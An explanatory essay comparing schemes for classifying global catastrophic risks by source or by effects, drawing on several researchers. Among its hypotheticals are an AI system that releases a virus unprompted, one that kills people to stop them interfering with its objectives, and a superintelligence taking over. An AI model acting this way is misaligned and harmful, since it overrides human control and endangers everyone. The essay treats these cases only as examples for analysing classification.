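# Whether catastrophic risks should be classified by their source or by their capability and effects

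## What it means to classify a catastrophe by source or by effect

Catastrophic risks are risks of harm on a scale that could set back or end human civilisation. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and accidents or attacks involving new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and governments that study or budget for these risks can classify them in two broad ways. Classifying by source means sorting risks by whether nature, people or an AI system starts the harm, and whether anyone intends it. Classifying by capability and effects means sorting them by what a threat could do, how the damage would spread and what humanity would have lost by the end. The choice changes which risks are grouped together, and can change which ones an agency ranks highest.

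### One pathogen, four sources

A virus that passes easily between people and kills a large share of those it infects could reach the population in four ways. It could jump from an animal or escape from a laboratory whose staff were trying to contain it. A terrorist group could release it, or an AI system could arrange the release without being told to.

The virus is the same in all four cases by stipulation, so the illness, the route of transmission and the death toll if nobody intervenes are the same too. (Real cases would be less tidy. An attacker could release the virus in several cities at once, and then the effects would change along with the source.) Someone who sorts by effect sees one class here, and someone who sorts by source sees four. Adding two more catastrophes to the list shows that the bases also join different things together:

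| Event | Class by source | Class by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Virus jumps from an animal | Nature | Pandemic |
| Virus escapes from a laboratory | People, by accident | Pandemic |
| Terrorists release the virus | People, on purpose | Pandemic |
| AI system releases the virus | AI system | Pandemic |
| Asteroid impact raises a dust cloud | Nature | Lost sunlight, failing food supply |
| Technical fault starts a nuclear war | People, by accident | Lost sunlight, failing food supply |

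An office that stockpiles food would group asteroid impacts with nuclear war, because both could cause food shortages. An office that inspects safety procedures at dangerous facilities would instead group nuclear faults with laboratory leaks and leave out asteroid impacts, which its inspections can't prevent.

Specialists have classified pandemics both by source and by effect. The review *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) quotes a widely accepted definition of "global catastrophic biological risks" that puts agents from three sources in one class. The agents may emerge naturally, be deliberately created and released, or escape from a laboratory, as long as they would cause a sudden disaster that governments and the private sector could not control. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) puts a natural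 pandemic, an escaped engineered pathogen and a terrorist release in three separate classes of origin.

### The basic terms

A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. The *Definition* from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) is slightly narrower. It includes any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption, but excludes armed conflict, so on a strict reading nuclear war would not be a catastrophic hazard.

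A *threat* is a hazard considered as something to defend against, but some governments use the word only for deliberate harm. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, which introduces the British government's public list of serious national risks, attributes threats to malign actors and describes accidents and natural hazards as "non-malicious" risks. Under this usage, the virus is a threat if terrorists release it but a non-malicious risk if it comes from an animal, so calling it a threat classifies it by source.

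UNDRR's *Definition* (2017) describes *vulnerability* as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people, assets or systems more susceptible to a hazard. *Risk* is the likelihood of loss or damage over a given period. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* explains it as the result of a hazard affecting people and places that are both exposed (in its path) and vulnerable.

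Any class based on final effects describes a hazard together with the society it strikes. *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023), a briefing note for UNDRR and the International Science Council, reviewed 302 hazards on a UN list and identified 10 that could escalate to a global catastrophe, but only if they meet matching vulnerabilities and exposures. For example, the same virus might do far more damage in a world with few hospitals than in one with many.

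A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious harm to humanity on a global scale. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a RAND assessment that Congress called for, describe it as the risk of incidents that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The US statutory text that Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks* covers only extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, also includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopian futures in which people survive.

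None of these definitions of catastrophic or existential risk mentions a source. Both sides agree that the size of a risk's effects makes it catastrophic, but they disagree about how to classify the risks that qualify.

### What "source" and "effect" contain

"Source" bundles together three questions, and the answers vary independently.

UNDRR classifies origins as natural, anthropogenic (mainly human activity) or socionatural (a mixture of the two). Even the animal virus is probably better classified as socionatural if people caught it because they had cleared a forest and moved in next to the animals.

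Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three levels of intent. The people involved may not foresee the harm, may foresee it without wanting it, or may want it. Laboratory staff who know that a virus could escape, and take precautions, are at the second level. Even when people intend harm, it may not be their final aim. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that in most wars the parties cause harm as a means to something else.

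One way to classify a catastrophe by source is by how many people took part in causing it. A laboratory leak and global warming are both unintended and caused by humans, but a leak needs only a handful of people, while global warming needs a large part of the world's population. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the boundary between "few" and "many" at roughly a hundred thousand to a million people. They admit that the boundary is blurred, but defend it because most plausible risks fall well to one side or the other. A company or a military unit could set off some of them, while others need the population of a major power.

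The AI release is hard to classify by all three criteria. One can say that the system started the pandemic, or trace the start back to the developers who built it. It is debatable whether the system intended anything, and there may be no people taking part at the moment of release. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat every risk that is not natural as in some sense anthropogenic, so their classification depends on what the people behind the system knew and wanted.

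Classification by capability and effects also has three parts, which are easy to confuse because a word such as "severity" seems to cover them all. *Capability* is what a threat could do if someone or something realised it. A virus in a locked freezer has its full capability but has had no effects. *Spread* is the route from local to global harm, including the systems that fail on the way. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin et al., 2018) bases its scheme largely on spread, sorting scenarios by the critical systems affected, the mechanism of global spread and the failure of prevention or mitigation. *Outcome* is the end state, such as the death of a share of humanity, collapse or extinction.

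An event's outcome depends on the conditions in which it occurs as well as on the capability of its cause. By the highest estimate that Sundaram and Mani give, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 100 million people, or 5.4 per cent of the world's population at the time. That is below the one-tenth that many authors require for a global catastrophe, but the same strain might have passed that mark in a more crowded or less healthy world. A laboratory can estimate the capability of a stored virus today, at least roughly, whereas any classification by outcome remains a forecast until the event is over.

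### End states against causes and processes

Sundaram and Mani divide the existing classifications slightly differently, into schemes that sort catastrophes by end state and schemes that sort them by causes or by the processes that lead from a cause to a disaster. Many of the end-state schemes come from philosophers, who want to know how much of humanity's future a catastrophe would destroy, and the end state is the right thing to look at for that purpose. Sundaram and Mani find the second group "perhaps more informative" for their own purpose, since it can direct research, prevention and mitigation towards the hazards most likely to do large-scale damage. This preference is natural because UNDRR and the International Science Council, which commissioned the review, both work to reduce disasters.

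Sundaram and Mani give a reason not to stop at end states, but it does not favor sorting by source over sorting by spread. They group causes and processes together, yet how a disaster spreads is part of its effects, and a scheme can describe the process in detail while ignoring who or what set it off. The scheme of Avin and colleagues is on the "cause and process" side, but none of its three dimensions is the origin of the event. The review also includes Tonn and Stiefel's pathway to extinction, which begins with the destruction of the world's oil resources and runs through the collapse of institutions to a few isolated survivors. Tonn and Stiefel remark that many other triggers could replace the first step. Capability does not fit neatly on either side of Sundaram and Mani's division, because the virus in the freezer has not yet caused or ended anything.

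### What makes a classification good

Computer security offers a usable set of tests for a classification. Howard and Longstaff wanted incident response teams to pool their records. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998), they say the categories of a satisfactory taxonomy should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. They warn that any taxonomy only approximates reality and will fall short somewhere.

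Overlap is the most common failing in official lists of risks. The 2023 edition of the British register sorted 89 risks into nine themes, including terrorism, cyber, state threats, and human, animal and plant health, and the trade magazine Professional Security reported that some risks fitted more than one. This happens because "terrorism" names a source and "human health" names the thing harmed, so a virus that terrorists release belongs under both. The problem remains in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which presents a "disease X" pandemic and a terrorist incident as separate spotlight risks. UNDRR likewise calls tsunamis hard to categorise, because an earthquake or other geological event starts them but they do their damage as water on a coast. The current UN list, which UNDRR (2025) describes, sorts 281 hazards by kind of process into eight types,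 such as geological, biological and technological, but a hazard can begin as one kind of process and become another.

Coverage is harder to check, because nobody can list the catastrophes that no one has thought of yet. Adding an "other" class does not help much. Howard and Longstaff found several such classes in an earlier taxonomy of security flaws and took them as a sign that its list might be incomplete. A scheme whose only sources are nature and people has a related problem, because it can include the AI release only by treating the system as an extension of its makers.

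Different people should also put the same case in the same class. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2024), in *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*, observe that practitioners use taxonomies to communicate beyond their own organisations, which will not work if two organisations classify the same event differently. After an event, people can agree on its effects more easily than on its source. Two investigators who disagree about where a virus came from will assign it to different source classes even if they share every definition, but both can count the dead. Before the event, classifying by effect has less of an advantage, because forecasts of the death toll may differ just as widely. Howard and Longstaff could refine their categories against years of recorded incidents, but catastrophes offer almost no such record, so agreement between classifiers has to be tested mostly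 on imagined cases.

A scheme can pass all these tests and still be of little use. One of the older schemes that Howard and Longstaff reviewed sorted computer attacks only by result: corruption of information, leakage of information, or denial of service. Many attacks fit exactly one category, but Howard and Longstaff judged that so few categories gave little insight. They were more interested in a grid that crossed types of perpetrator with types of effect. They thought its cells were neither logical nor intuitive, but that the link between perpetrators and results was worth keeping.

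The choice of classes also affects rankings. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, argue that defining categories requires value choices, which can affect the resulting order in important ways. To use invented figures, suppose an agency puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century at 4 per cent, with 1 per cent from each of the four sources, and the chance of some other, equally severe catastrophe at 2 per cent. Pandemics rank first if they are a single entry, but the other catastrophe ranks first if they are split into four, although no estimate has changed. Morgan and colleagues advise most agencies to begin with initiating events or with environmental loadings (roughly, what enters the environment), and then to adjust the result for other considerations, borrowing from several schemes. Agencies that follow this advice start with something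 close to source, but that does not make source more important.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues choose their classes by asking, "How might this affect policy towards these risks?" For this reason, they don't sort risks by the kind of natural process or the life-support system at stake. Their test is stricter than asking whether a classification offers insight, because it gives no reason to separate two classes that call for the same action in every respect.

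Whether to classify the virus by source or by effect depends on whether it has started to spread. Before anyone is infected, each source requires different preventive work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest research to identify natural hazards; safety norms and fail-safe design to prevent accidents; and, against malicious groups, action against extremism and limits on access to dangerous information. They say that natural and engineered pandemics might need different policies even if both spread in the same way. Once the virus is spreading, doctors need the same tests, vaccines and hospital beds wherever it came from. So Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give each risk three separate classifications, based on how it starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it could reach everybody. A health ministry that followed them would divide its prevention budget by source and keep a single budget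 for vaccines.

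## Classifying by source

The source classes of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from a simple observation. People tend to notice activities that hurt them and to avoid or discourage them, so a process that threatens everyone needs some way around that habit. Each class describes a different way around it. A natural risk, such as a large asteroid, gets past because no people are involved in starting it. The other six classes combine the number of people involved with the three levels of intent:

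| People needed | They don't foresee the harm | They foresee it but don't want it | They want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Unseen risk | Accident risk | Malicious risk |
| Many | Latent risk | Commons risk | Conflict risk |

A small group is most likely to create an unseen risk by doing something new. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest nanotechnology, advanced AI and high-energy physics experiments as examples, because the people involved might not know that anything could go badly wrong. An accident risk, such as a laboratory leak, is one that the people involved had thought of and partly understood. Malicious risks are mostly extreme forms of terrorism. Attackers count as malicious if they meant to do harm, even if they didn't mean to kill everybody.

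A large group of people may go on damaging the whole world for one of three reasons. They may not know about the damage, usually because it is delayed or indirect (a latent risk). Asbestos was an example on a smaller scale, since people used it widely before anyone realised that it made them ill. A group may also know about the damage but carry on because its members can't agree to stop together, as with global warming (a commons risk). Or people may be trying to hurt each other, as in wars and genocides (conflict risks).

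The boundary between few and many, at roughly 100,000 to a million people, is hard to apply to nuclear war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm as an accident, and one that grows out of a conventional war as a conflict. In both cases a few people in a chain of command could launch the weapons, but the conventional war needs the support of a whole population. The class therefore depends on how far back in the chain of events one starts counting the people involved.

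### Other places to draw the line

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* uses only two classes. Exogenous risks are broadly unrelated to human activity, and include asteroid impacts, exploding stars and vast lava flows. Endogenous risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and AI, are caused by human activity or closely linked to it. A footnote adds natural pandemics to the endogenous class, because people spread them through contact with the environment and one another.

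Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a natural pandemic as natural because they look at how the outbreak began. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not dispute the facts, but he looks at how the disease spreads, which is part of its effects. His two classes therefore mix source and spread.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has separate chapters on natural, anthropogenic and future risks. The anthropogenic chapter covers nuclear war and climate change, and the future chapter covers engineered pandemics and AI. But people would cause most of the future risks too, so the "future" category is based on timing rather than source. This suits a book about how humanity's risks are changing. However, a reader who wants to group risks by source has to combine the two chapters, and a technology can stop being a future risk without any change in who would cause the harm.

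### Agents who might want a catastrophe

Torres (2016) complained in *Agential Risks* that writers on existential risk had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly studied the agents who might use them. Torres imagines one world with many technologies that could wipe out its peaceful, compassionate inhabitants, and another with only one such technology but warlike inhabitants. Anyone who counted only the technologies would wrongly judge the first world to be more dangerous.

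Torres describes five types of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose:

- superintelligent AI systems
- "idiosyncratic actors", meaning individuals or groups with private grievances
- ecoterrorists who want to save the planet from humanity or from industry
- religious terrorists, above all those who expect an imminent apocalypse
- rogue states

To cause extinction deliberately, people would have to accept their own deaths and want everyone else to die. Torres thinks this rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it, and finds no notable religious group that has met both conditions. For example, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected its members to survive the war it predicted. An attacker could permanently damage civilisation without meeting such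 strict conditions, so rogue states remain a possible source of that risk.

Some of the evidence for this typology is weak because nobody can check it. Torres takes people who carried out much smaller attacks and asks whether they would have pressed a button that destroyed humanity or civilisation. Torres usually concludes that they would have, or probably would have.

Torres also separates terror from error, but differently from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. Suppose a rogue state fires nuclear missiles to gain power and unexpectedly causes a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sunlight and crops fail. Torres treats this as an error because the state didn't want an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the launch as intentional because they ask only whether people were trying to cause harm. The two classifications differ here even if the leaders' intentions are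 fully known.

In a later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres sorts agents by four possible goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Torres considers these goals largely independent of motive, so an analyst who knows that a group is religious or environmentalist can't infer which goal it would pursue. Torres is still classifying sources, but by the effects they want to cause.

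### Natural events and human failures

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth. Governments have a spacecraft that could deflect it, but they quarrel over who should pay, and the asteroid hits. Torres classifies asteroids as natural risks, while noting that technology might neutralise them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also call the risk natural, but add that any explanation of how it came about must include why people failed to prevent it.

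They seem right to keep the label. If failing to deflect the asteroid made its source human, its classification could change as spacecraft improved. If someone had deliberately steered it towards Earth, the source would be human, because there would be no hazard without that person. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish people who create a risk from people in a position to reduce it, and the quarrelling governments only failed to reduce one.

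Classifying a disaster by its source can leave out most of what explains it. *Extinction of the human species* includes the possibility that a world damaged by nuclear war would lack the resources to divert an asteroid. The asteroid would still be a natural source, but anyone who wanted to learn from the disaster would need to know about the war.

In 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan and caused a serious accident. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention it as an example of how an event can interact with technology that concentrates power. Whether the source was natural depends on which harm one is classifying. The wave drowned people along the coast and would have done so without the plant. It also triggered the radioactive release, but that was possible only because people had built and fuelled reactors there.

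*Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021) argues that eruptions at 3 to 6 on the volcanic explosivity index could have catastrophic effects if they happened close to critical infrastructure. According to the paper, researchers have usually looked for global catastrophes among the largest eruptions, those at 7 or 8. PreventionWeb gives shipping passages, submarine cables and air routes as examples of critical infrastructure. A 2022 conference abstract by Mani and colleagues, *Lower magnitude volcanic eruptions as Global Catastrophic Risk*, identifies seven "pinch points" where this infrastructure meets volcanic regions, including the Strait of Malacca and the Mediterranean. They say people have put efficiency ahead of resilience in these places.

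Their example is the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which reached only 4 on the index but closed European airspace and disrupted supply chains around the world. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia some 75,000 years ago threw out about 20,000 times as much material. Eyjafjallajökull shows that a modest eruption can cause disruption far away, but it fell far short of a global catastrophe, and it is very uncertain how much worse an eruption at one of the pinch points would be. Mani has called eruptions of this size the more probable route to catastrophe. That may be true, since they happen much more often than giant ones, but no moderate eruption on record has caused a global catastrophe.

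The eruption differs from Fukushima in that a reactor contains something dangerous that people put there, while cables and cargo ships mostly do not. People made themselves dependent on a narrow strait, but the volcano supplied the destructive force. So it is reasonable to call the eruption natural and to record the dependence as a vulnerability.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's two classes are harder to apply here. If natural pandemics are endogenous because people spread them, an eruption that does its damage through human trade should be endogenous too. He lists volcanic eruptions as exogenous, but he has much larger ones in mind, whose damage need not depend on shipping routes.

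### Baum's argument about natural risk

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, thinks that nearly all natural risks depend on human systems in similar ways. He mainly disputes an argument from humanity's long survival. *Extinction of the human species* cites one version, in which the survival of the genus *Homo* implies that exogenous risks have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year.

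Baum illustrates the reasoning with a simpler formula. If a species has survived for *n* years with the same extinction risk each year, a rough estimate of that annual risk is 1/(3*n*). For 200,000 years of human history, this gives 1 in 600,000, or less than 0.2 per cent per thousand years. For nuclear weapons, which had existed for only 77 years when Baum did the calculation, it gives about 1 in 230 per year. The second estimate is higher because 77 years is too short a record to rule out a high risk, not because nuclear war is known to be that likely to cause extinction. Several authors have concluded that natural risks are probably much smaller than anthropogenic ones.

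The formula only works if the risk has stayed constant. Baum accepts that asteroids and volcanoes have probably behaved in much the same way throughout human history, but the way people live has changed. The survival of small, scattered groups who found their own food is weak evidence about a civilisation that depends on power grids and long supply chains. The record also shows only that humans have avoided extinction, and civilisation could collapse without everybody dying. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, in forms very unlike the present one.

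Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. For most of history, a moderate solar storm harmed nobody. In 1859 one disrupted telegraph systems, and a similar storm today could damage power networks and satellites. Another interfered with an American missile-warning site in 1967, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming the site's radar before an attack. Small asteroids could cause the same confusion, since one explodes with the force of a nuclear weapon every few years or decades. Baum counted seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or similar object prompted some military reaction.

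Baum thinks human activity could affect every natural catastrophe except the explosion of a nearby star. He finds the distinction between natural and anthropogenic risks so blurred in the other cases that abandoning it entirely may help.

Other researchers share at least part of this view. Mani, Erwin and Johnson, in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, say that the risks from large eruptions and asteroid impacts have grown as societies have become more complex. Korhonen's blog post *On extinction risk, commons risk, and “natural” disasters* objects to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' separate class for natural risks. It argues that natural processes create only hazards, which become disasters because of what people do or fail to do. Poor and marginalised people routinely suffer most, because they can't afford safer land or stronger houses. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* describes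 a similar change across the field, as researchers have moved from tracing how one trigger leads to one catastrophe to studying networks that can fail in many ways.

One can accept almost all of this and still keep the label. An investigator can write that lightning started a house fire without denying that the house was made of wood. Baum himself draws the rough distinction by the origin of the hazard, and in most of his examples human activity enters later, through the people exposed and how vulnerable they are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have separate classes for how a catastrophe grows and how it reaches everybody, which can cover those factors. Baum's argument does show that we can't infer that a risk is small because it is natural, since its size depends on much more than its origin, but it gives less reason to stop recording the origin.

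But this reply has a problem if the label describes the first event. Suppose a small asteroid explodes, officers mistake it for a missile, and a nuclear war begins. Classifying by the first event would group the war with giant asteroid impacts, but the sensible precautions would be better warning systems and more time to check an alarm. The same precautions guard against a false alarm from a faulty circuit, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would class as an accident. The label works better if it describes what does the damage, which in this case is warheads that people built.

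Some pandemics have mixed sources even under this rule. A virus that evolves on a factory farm results from both natural selection and the way people keep animals. UNDRR's term "socionatural" describes it better than "natural" or "anthropogenic".

### Climate change before and after people knew

People clearly produce the greenhouse gases behind present-day global warming. Yet Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the risk in different classes at different times, even though the gases are the same. The risk was latent for the many decades when people burned fossil fuels on a large scale without realising that this contributed to climate change. It is now a commons risk because people know this but fail to act together.

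The move has no exact date because knowledge rarely reaches everyone at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say of small groups that a risk keeps many features of an unseen one if the people creating it are largely unaware of it, even if others know. The same should apply to large groups. If scientists understood warming before most motorists did, the risk was latent for the motorists and a commons risk for the scientists. Part of it may still be latent, since people could trigger a catastrophic shift they don't foresee if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

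Whether people know about a danger matters in practice, because those who don't know need research and warnings, while those who know and carry on need an agreement that gives them an incentive to stop. But a label that depends on knowledge needs a date, because it can change once people learn of the danger. Torres avoids this problem by calling climate change an accidental by-product of industry, and Ó hÉigeartaigh by calling it endogenous. Both labels fit equally well before and after the discovery, so a policymaker can't learn from either whether ignorance is still the obstacle.

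The word "latent" can also mislead. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper on catastrophic warming, uses it for a risk that is dormant under some conditions and becomes active under others, even if everybody knows about the risk.

### Sources with aims of their own

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns rapidly and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class its origin as unseen, because in 2020 they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave like that. Whether the system kills deliberately doesn't affect this class, only their classification of how a catastrophe reaches everybody, which has a class for deliberate actors, human or not.

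By their own test, the origin may have changed since. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter, quoted in *Extinction of the human species*, that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Developers who know of that warning can't easily claim that the harm was unforeseen. The scenario might now be an accident risk, although that class also requires some understanding of how the harm would come about, and researchers could disagree on whether that understanding exists. Either way, "accident" would describe only the developers' state of mind, so it would be a strange word to use alone for an event in which the system pursued people on purpose.

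Torres defines an agent as any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, so an AI system with at least human-level intelligence would itself be an agent. Such a system could be dangerous without being hostile. One with the goal of making paperclips might use people as raw material because they were in the way. Programmers who deliberately made a system hostile would also be dangerous agents, but they would cause harm indirectly, through the system.

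There is a fair argument for tracing a risk no further back than the AI system. The source of a terrorist attack is normally taken to be whoever chose to carry it out, not the parents and teachers without whom that person could not have done it. The same reasoning applies to an AI system only if the system chooses in the relevant sense. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, reviews different kinds and levels of agency and describes it broadly as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. If agency comes in levels, there may be no single point at which a tool becomes a source.

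The comparison with parents is imperfect because developers decide how to train a system and whether to release it, which is more control than any parent has. Leaving developers out of the label would hide the people a regulator could most easily influence. It seems better to record both that people built the system and that the aims were its own.

A hypothetical extraterrestrial civilisation that attacked Earth unprompted would have aims but no human builders. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would have to class it as natural, alongside asteroids, because no people are involved. "Exogenous" would fit better. Torres classes as anthropogenic a version in which scientists accidentally attract hostile aliens by sending messages into space. This looks like the reverse of the Fukushima case, since the scientists set off the attack but neither made the attackers nor chose their aims.

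### What the source label can still mean

The most defensible meaning of "source" after these cases is whoever or whatever produced the thing that does the damage. The trigger needs a separate entry, because it can be natural when the source is human and human when the source is not. Intent needs one too, and the entry should say whose intent it was:

| Case | What produced the danger | What set it off | Who aimed at harm |
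|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that governments fail to deflect | Nature | Nature | Nobody |
| Radioactive release at Fukushima | People | Tsunami | Nobody |
| Moderate eruption near cables and shipping | Nature | Nature | Nobody |
| Climate change from fossil fuels | People | People | Nobody |
| AI system that kills people to protect its own objectives | People | The system | The system, as a means |
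| Aliens who attack after receiving a message | Aliens | People | Aliens |

A source label helps in deciding whom to approach. Governments can regulate a reactor's operators and negotiate over emissions, but they can't deter an asteroid. The label helps much less in deciding what to protect. The asteroid and the eruption have identical entries in the table, but preparing for the asteroid might mean building a spacecraft and storing food, while preparing for the eruption might mean laying the next cable somewhere else.

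## Classifying by outcome and spread

A nuclear war might kill everyone, or it might leave survivors who never rebuild an industrial society. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put these outcomes in different classes, even though they could have the same cause. He first sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal.

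Bostrom then divided existential risks into four classes by their effect on humanity's future. Some definitions refer to posthumanity, a stage that people or their successors might reach with far more advanced technology.

- A *bang* is a fairly sudden disaster that drives intelligent life to extinction, such as a large asteroid impact.
- A *crunch* leaves people alive but permanently unable to reach posthumanity, perhaps because earlier generations used up the coal and minerals that were easiest to extract.
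- A *shriek* is a posthuman future that contains only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. A stable world government with mistaken ethical convictions might bring one about.
- A *whimper* is a posthuman civilisation that slowly and irrevocably loses almost everything people value.

These classes do not group risks by source. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligent AI system as a bang, because it might kill everyone, and also as a shriek, because it might take over and carry out the faulty goals its makers gave it. The bangs include both a natural disease and a virus built by a terrorist. Bostrom also considers speed, and counts conquest by hostile aliens as a whimper because he expects it, if at all, in the distant future, when humanity might have spread so far that conquering it would take a long time.

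Shrieks are the hardest to identify because, as Bostrom admits, nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive today, then reaching posthumanity eighty years from now could be a shriek, because almost all of those people would have died. Bostrom leaves open what counts as desirable, so two people could agree on every fact about a future and still put it in different classes.

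### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk unnecessarily high, which put events that would cause mass suffering in a lesser category. Bostrom does say that an endurable risk can still be very serious. His example is a Nazi-style empire that lasted for a decade, which he describes as extremely horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover. His scheme is useful for comparing effects on the very long-term future. It is much less useful to a government, because it puts a world war with conventional weapons in the same category as a global recession, since both are global and endurable.

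Researchers have therefore proposed lower thresholds for a global catastrophe. According to *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation suggested the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population. *Climate Endgame*, by Luke Kemp and colleagues, proposes at least 25 per cent, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The forum post *civilizational vulnerabilities* quotes Bostrom's definition of "civilizational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

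In a world of about 8 billion people, 10 million deaths would be roughly one person in 800, and 10 per cent would be 800 million people. Sundaram and Mani put the death toll of Covid-19 at 7 million, or up to 20 million on upper estimates. By deaths alone, the pandemic met the lowest threshold only if the true toll was at least 10 million, and it fell far short of the others. It would also have met the lowest threshold if it caused economic losses of 10 trillion dollars, whatever the death toll. The 1918 influenza pandemic meets the lowest threshold but none of the others, even on the highest estimate of its deaths.

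Sundaram and Mani call both the 10 million and the 10 per cent figures arbitrary. Kemp and colleagues also considered 10 per cent arbitrary, and chose 25 per cent to separate catastrophes without historical precedent from those that humanity has already been through. It isn't clear that 25 per cent does this. Sundaram and Mani cite estimates that the Black Death killed more than half of the world's population, which would put it above 25 per cent too. Kemp and colleagues mention the Black Death as a plausible case of "global decimation", their term for a loss of 10 per cent, so they presumably have a lower toll in mind.

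An arbitrary line does little harm if few cases lie close to it. A bigger problem is that a death toll leaves out the condition of the survivors. The world might recover more easily from losing a tenth of humanity evenly across the globe than from losing the same number of people in the few places that make most of its medicines. In 2014, Baum and Handoh defined a global catastrophe without using a number, as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves that system in a significantly worse state. Sundaram and Mani find this definition more meaningful, although it doesn't cover long-term effects. It is also harder to apply, because judgments about resilience are more open to dispute than a count of deaths.

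### Which systems fail and how the failure spreads

Knowing the outcome of a catastrophe helps a planner judge how bad it would be, but not where to interrupt it. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin and colleagues break each scenario into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate the catastrophe.

They use a large asteroid as an example. People lack the technology to deflect it, so prevention fails. The impact raises a cloud of dust that spreads around the world. The dust blocks sunlight for so long that farms can't feed everyone, which makes food the critical system. Changing any of these three parts could make the result much less severe. A spacecraft able to deflect the asteroid would prevent the impact. Dust that settled quickly might confine the famine to one region, and a way of producing enough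 food without sunlight would keep survivors alive.

Avin and colleagues define a critical system as any system or process that could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form if disturbed beyond a certain limit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45 of them in the paper. Avin and colleagues arrange these systems in seven groups, ranging from the physical and chemical conditions of the planet, through cells, organs and whole organisms, to ecosystems and technology. People die directly if the lower systems fail, while higher systems, such as food supply and health care, keep the population at its present size. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap. For example, ocean acidity is linked to the carbon cycle, so a scenario that disturbs one will often belong under both.

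There are three kinds of spread mechanism. Some natural processes, such as the movement of air and water, work on a global scale. Human networks, such as air travel and the internet, can carry other dangers. Replicators, which include viruses, computer worms and even ideas, copy themselves. A danger can spread by several mechanisms at once. A virus that infected many species of fish would spread much faster on ocean currents, and in a modern pandemic a replicator spreads through air travel.

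Avin and colleagues place eight scenarios on a grid of systems and spread mechanisms. Volcanic super-eruptions overlap with asteroid impacts and nuclear wars on this grid because all three could reduce sunlight and disrupt the food supply. Researchers can also use the grid to look for catastrophes that nobody has thought of, by taking a combination of system and mechanism that no known scenario fills and asking whether anything could fill it. A plain list of hazards doesn't show these gaps. Avin and colleagues don't promise that the search would find everything, and a combination may be empty because it is impossible.

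### How damage grows and reaches everyone

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks by the opportunities people have to step in, rather than by the particular system that fails. They look at how a catastrophe grows from the moment people could first react to actual damage. If the effects are already enormous by then, the risk is *large*. If the effects are still small, it is a *leverage* risk when they can grow by a huge factor in a few steps, and a *cascading* risk when they can grow in many moderate steps.

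An asteroid strike is a large risk because people have no time to act between the first damage and global damage. Spotting the asteroid years earlier would help prevent a strike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't count that as a response. Nuclear war is a leverage risk because a few people in a chain of command can set off an arsenal. There are few chances to stop such a war as it escalates, although blocking a single step could make a great difference. Epidemics cascade, so the same effort achieves much more if it comes early.

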